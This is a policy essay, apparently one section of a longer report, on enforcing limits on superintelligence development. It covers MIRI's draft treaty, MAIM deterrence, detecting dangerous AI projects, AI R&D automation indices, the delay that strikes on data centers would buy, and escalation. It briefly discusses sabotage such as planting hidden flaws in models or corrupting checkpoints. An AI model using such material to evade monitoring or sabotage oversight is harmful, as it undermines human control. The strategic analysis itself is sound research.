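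One of critics' three main objections, made by Global Times, is that such proposals legitimize attacks on civilian industry. The book's treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is especially open to this charge because it lets only members own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In the members' eyes, a country that never signed would thus lose the right to run an ordinary large data center. One LessWrong reader called this danger "GPU imperialism".

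The norm against attacking data centers is already weak. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. MIRI's proposed rules on public justification and civilian harm would set a stricter standard than Iran's, but they would also give governments a new reason to attack, which a government could cite insincerely.

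Another reply is that threats drive countries outside the treaty to hide their work, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak. Brookings notes that data centers are hard to conceal, so hiding one would at least slow such a country down. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet but might appear as governments recognize what is at stake. Enforcement by airstrike would give those governments another reason to build them. MIRI's best answer is that a hidden data center is useless without chips, so controlling chip factories matters more than threatening to bomb data centers.

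MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world handles states that seek dangerous technology, but both are discouraging precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. After years of sabotage and two bombing campaigns against Iran's nuclear program, nobody outside the country can account for its enriched uranium.

The hardest objection to answer is that force can't be used against the strongest states. The United States and China have most of the advanced AI, would run the proposed council, and have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other could attack only by risking nuclear war, a risk Yudkowsky accepted in his essay. Few governments share his estimate of the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement today. Between those two countries, the treaty would have to rest on inspections, spying by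 each side, and a shared fear of losing control. Threats of sabotage like those in MAIM might help. When enforced against other countries, the treaty would look more like something two powers impose than a rule that applies to everyone.

### Small states, large states and companies

The proposals differ most in whom they would put at risk.

| | Yudkowsky's essay | MIRI's draft agreement | Stokes's exercise |
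|---|---|---|---|
| Small state that stays out | Airstrike if it builds a large cluster | Offers of access, denial of chips, sanctions, then force | Outside its scope |
| Large state that stays out | The same, accepting some risk of nuclear war | Strong economic pressure to join; force allowed but very dangerous | China is the only case, with strikes the most dangerous option |
| Private company | Shut down wherever it is, with no exceptions | Police and regulators in member states; sanctions or force elsewhere | A Chinese company could be a target; American companies carry on |

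Among states that refuse to join the treaty, a small one with few chips would be the easiest to bomb, but also the least likely to need bombing. A small state that hosts many chips for foreign companies, as some Gulf states do, would be a harder case. An attack there would destroy foreign property and might kill foreign workers, so the attacker would have to deal with the owners' governments as well as the host's. MIRI considers it vital that countries with large stocks of chips join, and expects trade to persuade most of them because they depend on the United States, China or both.

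A large member that changes its mind is a bigger problem than a large state that never joins. The draft requires 12 months' notice before withdrawal, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and the departing state must help neutralize its chips during that time. After it leaves, it could still be attacked if it races for superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would have little reason to give notice or hand over its chips. The rule would work on a country that depends on the other members for trade, but hardly at all on the United States or China.

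The two kinds of proposal differ most clearly in how they treat companies. Under the draft treaty, a domestic agency would enforce the rules in each member state, so a developer that broke them would face inspection and prosecution rather than a military strike. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. Stokes's exercise covers only China, not an American company attempting the same thing. That scope is consistent with a fear of Chinese power. But if the fear is that nobody can control the AI, a company in California is as dangerous as one in Beijing, and a US plan to strike only the Chinese company would not address the danger from the American one.

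## Detecting a dangerous AI project in time

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a member could attack on "credible evidence", and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on rivals noticing when one of them goes too far. Under either scheme, a government would need to know that a project exists, what it is training and how close it is to dangerous capabilities, with enough confidence to justify an attack. In 2007, US agencies were confident that Syria had a reactor but not that it had a weapons program, and Bush declined to bomb it. Outsiders can likewise find an AI project's building much more easily than they can find out what it is for.

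### What outsiders can see

The largest data centers are too big to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their size partly from satellite images and building permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An intelligence service could estimate data centers' size at least as well, and could also use what it knows about chip orders and power contracts.

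Smaller projects are much harder to spot. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish a run of that size in a month if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 1.4 megawatts, less than one six-hundredth of Colossus 2's power. Nobody expects a run this small to produce superintelligence today, but the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

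It is also hard to tell a site's purpose from its size. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments, and a developer can switch between these uses without changing anything outside the building. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved so much work to other models that the total hardly changed. A rival measuring the site's electricity use would probably have missed the restriction, and would be just as likely to miss a switch to more dangerous work.

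### Arnold's objection and the reply

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, underestimates this problem. He expects governments to watch chips, computing power and data centers, although better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a model that had cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. This is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but weaker evidence that a rival could pull far ahead unseen, because R1 roughly caught up with American models without surpassing them.

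Arnold also thinks progress may come too fast for spies to report it. In the most extreme case, the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it would take minutes, hours or days. Even slower progress would be hard to follow across many developers. He counts at least a dozen in the United States alone, some of them working at several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American companies have lax security and Chinese ones work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens more freely. However, Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so foreigners can examine them.

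Spying can also make matters worse, because the access that lets a state judge a rival's progress would also let it steal the rival's work, and the target can't tell which it is doing. A developer that fears sabotage has reason to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold as a weak point in comparisons with nuclear weapons.

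Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They think governments can already see a good deal, because intelligence agencies have reason enough to spy on foreign AI companies and weak security makes the companies' secrets accessible. They also expect that an intelligence recursion would leave rivals time to act, and that states will negotiate inspections once the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to accept them.

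They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove a frightened government's temptation to attack. But this reply is a weaker defense of MAIM as advice to governments. A state that threatens to attack at a certain point needs to be able to tell when its rival has reached it, and a rival that doubts the state can tell has less reason to stop.

Relying on lax security is also a problem, because companies have good reasons to fix it. Delaney says that people who want a MAIM standoff to work might oppose the highest grade of security for AI companies, because it would stop rival governments from monitoring them. Weaker security would also leave those companies easier to steal from. He adds that even with an accurate picture of American AI development, China's leaders might not know what it would lead to, and that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's kind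 of AI can become superintelligent.

Whistleblowers could provide some of the information that satellites can't. An employee may know what a training run is for and whether the results alarmed the people who saw them. But outsiders would struggle to check a single insider's account. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used it in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. An honest engineer could also mislead outsiders by mistaking one team's success for the whole company's.

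### A threshold without a number

The IAEA can use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a warning level for a bomb. Hendrycks's suggested red line for AI is thousands of systems doing fully automated research. There is no similar measure for that, and the evidence published in 2026 suggests that automation happens gradually.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. No measured area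 had reached AL5.

Suppose a rival had decided to act when half the work reached AL4. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, Anthropic would reach that threshold nearly six months after August. If the share kept multiplying at the same rate as before, it would take about five weeks. The February and August figures fit either path, so a government couldn't tell from them whether it has time to negotiate.

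The index is also hard to compare with anything else. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic built it from its own Slack messages and documents. The company concedes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky. Earlier in the year, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

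OpenAI used a different measure. On 6 September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Yet people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. The announcement describes a real change in how the company works, but a foreign analyst could read it as either a warning or advertising.

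The best independent evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

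The report did not settle whether Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, based on her colleagues' findings, thought it already had. Anthropic had not yet published its own judgment. A rival government deciding whether to attack would have to answer the same question with less evidence.

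### What an intelligence service could have inferred

An analyst with only public sources would probably have missed the acceleration, or at least its size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd looked at benchmark results, company revenue and the price of computing power. He found mixed signs and thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. His method was reasonable for someone outside the companies, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself*, from June, that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

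Most of the missing evidence was in models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace, and METR's estimate was 1.9 once it included results from the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

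Anthropic's official disclosures would not have corrected the mistake. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

A spy inside Anthropic might have learned about the new models, but stolen information could also have pushed the estimate too high. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A foreign service that stole the poll results but couldn't interview anyone might have reported that Anthropic was rapidly pulling ahead.

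Anthropic is also an unusually easy case because it invited outsiders in. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. A secret government project would release nothing. After 1981, Iraq's hidden nuclear program grew for years while inspectors visited the country's declared sites.

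### False alarms and missed projects

Arnold worries about two opposite mistakes. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design, and Washington would do nothing until it was too late.

Missing fewer dangerous projects often means flagging more harmless ones, and vice versa. Suppose a government watches 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 50 are dangerous. A warning sign, such as a sudden purchase of chips, appears in 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The government would flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged project has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. That is below the 40 percent at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier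 example of preventive war.

| Evidence | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning sign | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| A sign that catches more dangerous projects | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| A sign that flags fewer harmless projects | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| Two independent signs, both required | 64% | 1% | 77% |

When dangerous projects are rare, reducing false alarms makes a warning about any one project much more reliable, while detecting more of the dangerous projects barely helps. Requiring two signs of danger gives the most confidence, but the government then misses 36 percent of dangerous projects instead of 20 percent. The signs also have to be independent, so two reports that trace back to the same informant count as one.

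A government that believes a missed project would mean permanent subjection may not wait for 77 percent, or even 40. Arnold describes how this could escalate. Each side suspects that looking close to superintelligence would lead the other to attack, so each has a reason to attack first.

### What verification could add

Checking where chips are would mainly reduce the number of missed projects. A server can send a chip a challenge that the chip can answer only with its built-in key, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Chips that stop answering, or answer from the wrong region, would give inspectors a reason to look for a hidden site. The method would not show what a chip is computing, and it can't cover chips already sold without such a key.

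Inspections inside data centers would do more to prevent false alarms. In Arnold's example, China could use them to show that its new chips really served a cloud network. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems do the inspecting, but both governments would have to trust those systems, and Arnold points out that such tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after the dangerous work is done.

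Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and to let them report incidents and monitor measures like the automation index. Regular figures from several companies would make a sudden change easier to recognize. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for the same purpose, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of labor. It also proposes tracking whether human oversight keeps up. A company could still choose flattering definitions, and Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators whom an American company invited.

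METR's review also showed that reassuring outsiders can conflict with keeping secrets. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, and it would be even stronger between hostile governments. Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by reporting only whether a project had crossed a set limit, but the two governments would first have to agree on that limit.

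None of these measures would replace espionage, because inspectors mostly see what a state declares. Iran had undeclared material and an uninspected enrichment plant despite a long-established inspection system. Delaney thinks a standoff could last only with sound verification, since otherwise each side would be tempted to break out first. But a register of every advanced chip would also give an attacker a list of targets, so a government that expects an attack even if it complies has good reason to refuse to provide one.

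## How much delay an attack on data centers would buy

A government that detected a dangerous AI project in time would still need to estimate how long an attack would delay it. Nobody has bombed a frontier AI project, but in 2026 Iran and Ukraine both hit large commercial data centers, and their owners have published a good deal about what they lost.

### Data centers under attack in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. AWS expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain,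 disrupting services* (2026).

More than six months later, AWS still could not restore access to its Bahrain operation or to one of its three availability zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). An availability zone (AZ) is a group of data centers, and AWS gives each region several so that customers can survive the loss of one. In Bahrain the damage reached more than one zone and, AWS said, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

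AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move out of the region after the March attack. Most had done so by April, so they kept working when the disruption of a second zone took the whole region offline. Others restarted elsewhere from backups. AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering data stored only in Bahrain.

The other campaign began with Russian strikes, which from 23 September damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. In October, Ukraine hit three of the five data centers of Yandex, often called Russia's Google, within a few days. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports that the sites at Sasovo and Vladimir stopped working entirely, while the one at Kaluga lost several modules. More than 80 of Yandex's cloud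 services had problems, and the disruption spread to banks, railway websites, grocery chains and state media.

By 29 October, about three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of every service, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). It had also arranged for other cloud companies to take over some customers' data and services. In November it said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the other 2.84 percent is permanently lost because the strikes wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex has since turned backups on by default and opened a new zone at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

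The effect on Russian AI is less clear. The data centers in Sasovo and Vladimir housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which it used to train AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicted a setback because the machines ran on American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Two weeks later, Inc. Russia (2026) reported that all three had survived undamaged and that Yandex had moved them to new sites. The report seems to rest on the word of Yandex, which had just withdrawn its financial forecast and had reason to reassure investors. If it is true, a strike can close a data center without damaging its most valuable chips.

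Neither campaign aimed to stop a frontier AI project. Iran was retaliating for the attack on its territory, and President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Sasovo strike a response to similar Russian attacks, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*. The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant under British sanctions, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that it was initially unclear which of the two was the target. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. Missiles aimed at a training cluster would probably do more damage than the drones did, and a training run can't move to another company's servers as easily as a bank's website can.

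The attacks in the Gulf may have had more influence on where future AI data centers go. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times based on anonymous sources, the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground. Work is expected to continue on the first phase, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Iran threatened that site in an April video but did not attack it. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

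### What is hard to replace and what survives

Chips are the most expensive part of a frontier data center and probably the hardest to replace in bulk. The Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. No supplier keeps that many chips in stock. Replacing them is harder still for a country under sanctions. A supercomputer specialist quoted in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* thought Yandex would struggle to rebuild even with enough money because of a global backlog for chips and other components.

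Power and cooling equipment also has waiting lists, and buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more. Chips that survive a strike can't be installed in every building, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling and older data centers would have to be rebuilt to provide it.

The model weights, training code and staff would mostly survive an attack on a data center if the developer keeps copies of the files elsewhere and few people are inside at the time. The algorithms would survive too, because the staff know them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale concludes that destroying data centers delays only the training of new models, since existing ones are fairly cheap to run. That is true of a few copies of a model, but fully automated AI research would need a great many chips, so an attack that destroyed most of a developer's chips would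 slow that research as well as training. pimpale also thinks a state that was falling behind would probably not feel desperate enough to bomb data centers until it was too late to matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a training run would take one data center 100 months. A developer with ten data centers of that size would finish in 10 months if nobody interfered. If an attacker destroys two of them after month 5, when half the work is done, the other eight need 6.25 months to finish the rest. The run then takes 11.25 months, a delay of a little over five weeks.

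If the same capacity is at one site, an attack after month 5 stops all work. If rebuilding takes 18 months, the developer resumes in month 23 and finishes in month 28, 18 months late.

The table shows the cases in between, with every destroyed site back in service after 18 months.

| Sites destroyed after month 5, out of ten equal sites | Run ends in month | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
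| 4 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 24.4 | 14.4 |
| All ten, or a single site of the same total capacity | 28 | 18 |

The delay grows much faster than the number of sites destroyed. The attacker in this example would have to destroy six of the ten sites to cause the six-month delay that Delaney used as his test of success. Yandex seems to work the same way. A source familiar with its systems told the news outlet The Bell that losing one data center need not be critical, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could threaten core services.

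Real data centers differ in capacity, which helps the attacker. If one site held half the developer's capacity, destroying it alone would delay the training run by five months.

If a project runs at a single site, an attack delays it by 18 months whenever it comes. If the project is spread across ten sites, destroying two of them delays it by 2.5 months at the start of the run, but by about a week after month 9. To delay a dispersed project much, an attacker has to strike early, when it knows least about what the project will produce.

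All these figures assume that the developer's checkpoints, its saved interim copies of the model, survive the attack. If it lost them and had to start again, the run on ten sites would end in month 17.5 after the loss of two sites, and the run on one site would end in month 33. Yandex's customers lost data only where they had no backups on the platform, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has good reason to store copies in another city. Bombing the data center wouldn't damage those copies, though a saboteur with inside access might corrupt them.

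### Training one model across several sites

The example also assumes that the ten sites can train one model together. Developers already train models this way. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models as one system. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites.

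Sites that train together need dedicated fiber links, which an attacker could also cut, and they lose some time waiting for one another. Suppose this makes all ten sites a fifth less productive. The run would then take 12.5 months without an attack, and 14.4 months if the attacker destroyed two sites after month 5, about half the 28 months that the single site needs after an attack. But dispersal adds 2.5 months even if nobody attacks, which is a long delay in a close race. Dispersal probably slows training less in the later stages, when many chips run separate copies of the model on practice tasks and have less to exchange.

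### How long rebuilding takes

An attack on data centers could plausibly buy eighteen months of delay, but the range is wide. Elon Musk's xAI said it got its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days in 2024, in an existing factory building. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that reaching a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly one to four years from the start of construction. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. After an attack, the developer would already have a site and a grid connection, which should speed up rebuilding, but its contractors might not want to return to a place that could be bombed again. More than six months after the Gulf strikes, AWS would not give a date for reopening, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

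If a developer has only one site, the delay equals the rebuilding time. The run in the example would therefore end in month 16 if rebuilding took six months and in month 46 if it took three years.

Few leading developers depend on one site, though, and they use much of their computing power for customers and experiments rather than for their largest training run. Suppose the developer also has a site half as large that serves customers, and needs two months after the attack to switch it to training. It would finish the remaining work ten months later, in month 17, cutting the delay from 18 months to 7. It would lose revenue, but a government that considered the project vital could cover the loss or take over chips from other companies.

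Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required computation, so 18 months of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of about 5.2. When the site reopened in month 23, the developer could discard its half-trained model and start again with better methods, needing only about 19 site-months. It would finish just before month 25 instead of in month 28. This estimate is probably optimistic for the developer, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the attack would have destroyed the chips they use.

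### Whether developers can protect themselves

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with their critics about how long AI projects will stay vulnerable. They argue that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that burying one is hardly practical. Building underground can take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be hard to expand if the developer later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the project during construction, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it afterward.

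If building underground takes three to five times as long as building above ground, a developer that could rebuild above ground in 18 months would need four and a half to seven and a half years to rebuild underground. A credible threat to strike again could therefore delay the developer longer than the first strike did, if it led the developer to rebuild underground.

One of Wildeford and Delaney's main arguments is that the developer could also spread out. They write that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training to another one, and that decentralized training makes AI systems less dependent on any particular facility. They also mention sites underground or in other defensible places. They present these as possibilities and don't estimate how long any of them would take.

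The attacks of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks and AWS's customers moved elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney would expect. But web services need few chips, and other companies had room for them, whereas nobody has half a million spare AI chips for a displaced training run. The attacks also showed that several AWS zones in one region can fail together, so sites are only separate if they are far apart or in different countries. Hendrycks and colleagues can also cite Sasovo, where cheap drones shut down a data center with tens of thousands of servers.

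The UAE's revised plan, as reported, suggests that builders prefer spreading data centers out to putting them underground. Most of the later phases would be spread over several locations. Officials are considering some underground construction, but the mountain sites they have discussed are for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Nobody knows yet what the plan will cost or how long it will take.

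Delaney agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that time spent on defenses could let a rival catch up. He adds that China could cause a delay without destroying anything by planting hidden flaws in American models, or merely claiming to have done so, which could stop the United States from trusting its own AI in military work.

A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently by a co-author of the MAIM proposal, suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power centralized and unprotected, even when the technology no longer required this. The writer thereby concedes part of the critics' case, because if developers can disperse whenever they choose, rivals can stop them only as long as the developers agree to stay exposed. A government planning to race would be the least likely to agree.

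### Delay compared with the followers

An attack on one developer doesn't stop the others. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. If an attack delayed the leader's next model by 18 months, a follower four months behind would pass the leader, and the world would get an equally capable model about four months late.

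Whether that delay justifies a bombing depends on what the attacker wants. A follower four months behind the leader would end up 14 months ahead if it attacked. A government that wanted to keep everyone from building superintelligence would gain only those four months, unless it also stopped the followers. If the leader had ten sites and lost two, it would be delayed by 1.25 months and would still be ahead.

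The four-month figure may understate the delay. It compares released models, and the leaders may have much better ones that they haven't released. Followers also learn from the leader, partly by training on the output of its models, so stopping the leader might slow them too. In that case the delay would be longer than four months, though nobody has measured how much longer.

### Reactors, centrifuges and chips

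Large AI training sites, like nuclear reactors, are conspicuous and slow to replace. But Iraq and Syria couldn't rent another reactor, while an AI developer that loses a site can turn to companies around the world that rent out AI chips, unless sanctions cut it off, as they have cut off Yandex.

Chips are more like centrifuges, which an owner can scatter over many small buildings. Iran could turn its 60 percent enriched uranium into weapons-grade material with a few surviving centrifuges, because most of the enrichment work is already done. But a model interrupted halfway through training still needs half of the computation, which would take the developer in the example more than four years on a single site with a tenth of the original capacity. Surviving checkpoints would therefore help a rival recover much less than surviving uranium would.

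That advantage disappears once the training run is complete. Each bomb Iran made would use up some of its uranium, but the owner of a finished model could run copies of it on any chips the attack missed.

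## How sabotage or strikes could escalate to war

A government deciding whether a few months' delay is worth an attack must also estimate how the target will respond. In the nuclear cases, the response ranged from nothing to a regional war.

| Year and target | The attack | Military response | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981, Iraq | Israel bombed a reactor and announced it | None at the time | Began a secret weapons program |
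| 2007, Syria | Israel bombed a hidden reactor and said nothing | None | Protested about its airspace and buried the ruins |
| 2010, Iran | Stuxnet, which no government has acknowledged | None in the open; US officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on a Saudi oil company and American banks | Replaced the broken centrifuges |
| 2025, Iran | Israel, then the United States, bombed nuclear sites | Over 500 missiles and about 1,000 drones fired at Israel; a pre-announced attack on a US base in Qatar | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
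| 2026, Iran | Israel and the United States began a wider war and killed the supreme leader | Attacks on Gulf states, including data centers; closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Barred inspectors from nearly every site |

Iraq did fire about 40 Scud missiles at Israel in 1991, but by then Saddam was fighting a US-led coalition and hoped to split off its Arab members by drawing Israel into the war. The Osirak raid was at most a minor motive.

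### Why the early targets held back

When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq was already at war with Iran and in a poor position to fight on a second front. Syria was weaker than Israel when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and Israel's silence about the strike made it easy for Assad not to retaliate. Iran's leaders could also more easily avoid retaliating for Stuxnet because they could describe the damage as minor software trouble. None of these governments had nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation.

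Iran was still the weaker side in 2025 and had no bomb, but Israel and the United States attacked openly, so its leaders couldn't pretend that nothing had happened. The attackers also went beyond the nuclear program, killing commanders and scientists in 2025 and the supreme leader in 2026, and Iran's retaliation grew. A target probably responds as much to what it expects the attacker to do next as to the damage, but five cases, three of them in one country, are too few to separate this from other causes.

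The United States and China are each strong enough to hit the other's forces, satellites, computer networks and trade. The United States also has several thousand nuclear warheads, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 operational ones. Those arsenals should make both the attacker and the victim more cautious. But they may also encourage smaller attacks, because a government that considers nuclear war unthinkable may expect its rival to absorb one. Deterrence theorists call this the stability-instability paradox.

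Secrecy is the condition most likely to hold, but only for cyber sabotage. The Chinese government could keep a ruined training run out of its press. The US government would find that harder, because US rules require listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, unless the attorney general grants a delay on security grounds. Nobody could hide a missile strike that took a data center's customers offline.

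### Retaliation in kind

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage so that each side has something to lose. That vulnerability would also give the victim of a first attack an obvious target for retaliation. If the United States wrecked a Chinese training cluster, China could attack a similar one in Indiana.

China has few conventional ways to hit a building in Indiana. It could use hackers or smuggle in drones, as Ukraine did to attack Russian bombers in June 2025. It could also fire a long-range missile, but the United States could not tell from radar whether the incoming warhead was nuclear. A missile strike that Beijing saw as proportionate retaliation might therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

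An American strike on an inland Chinese data center would probably have to begin with attacks on radars and missile batteries on the mainland, and China could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear forces. Israel spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defenses before American B-2s bombed Fordow, and China's defenses are far stronger. China's government has steered new data centers toward inland provinces including Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which also contain fields of nuclear missile silos. The data centers and silo fields are hundreds of kilometers apart, but Chinese commanders watching bombers approach would have little time to work out which ones they were heading for.

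### A cyber intrusion mistaken for preparation for war

A hacker inside a data center's network can copy files, corrupt a training run or wait for orders to shut the data center down, and the defender sees the same access in each case. In February 2024, US agencies said that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had gained access to American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. The group had done little visible damage, but the US government still interpreted its presence as preparation for war. China denied the accusation.

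AI data centers are open to the same interpretation because some of their owners also work for the military. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion. A saboteur targeting a training run could end up in a system that commanders depend on. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, considers how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to identify the attacker. Earlier research had largely neglected the strategic effects of such attacks.

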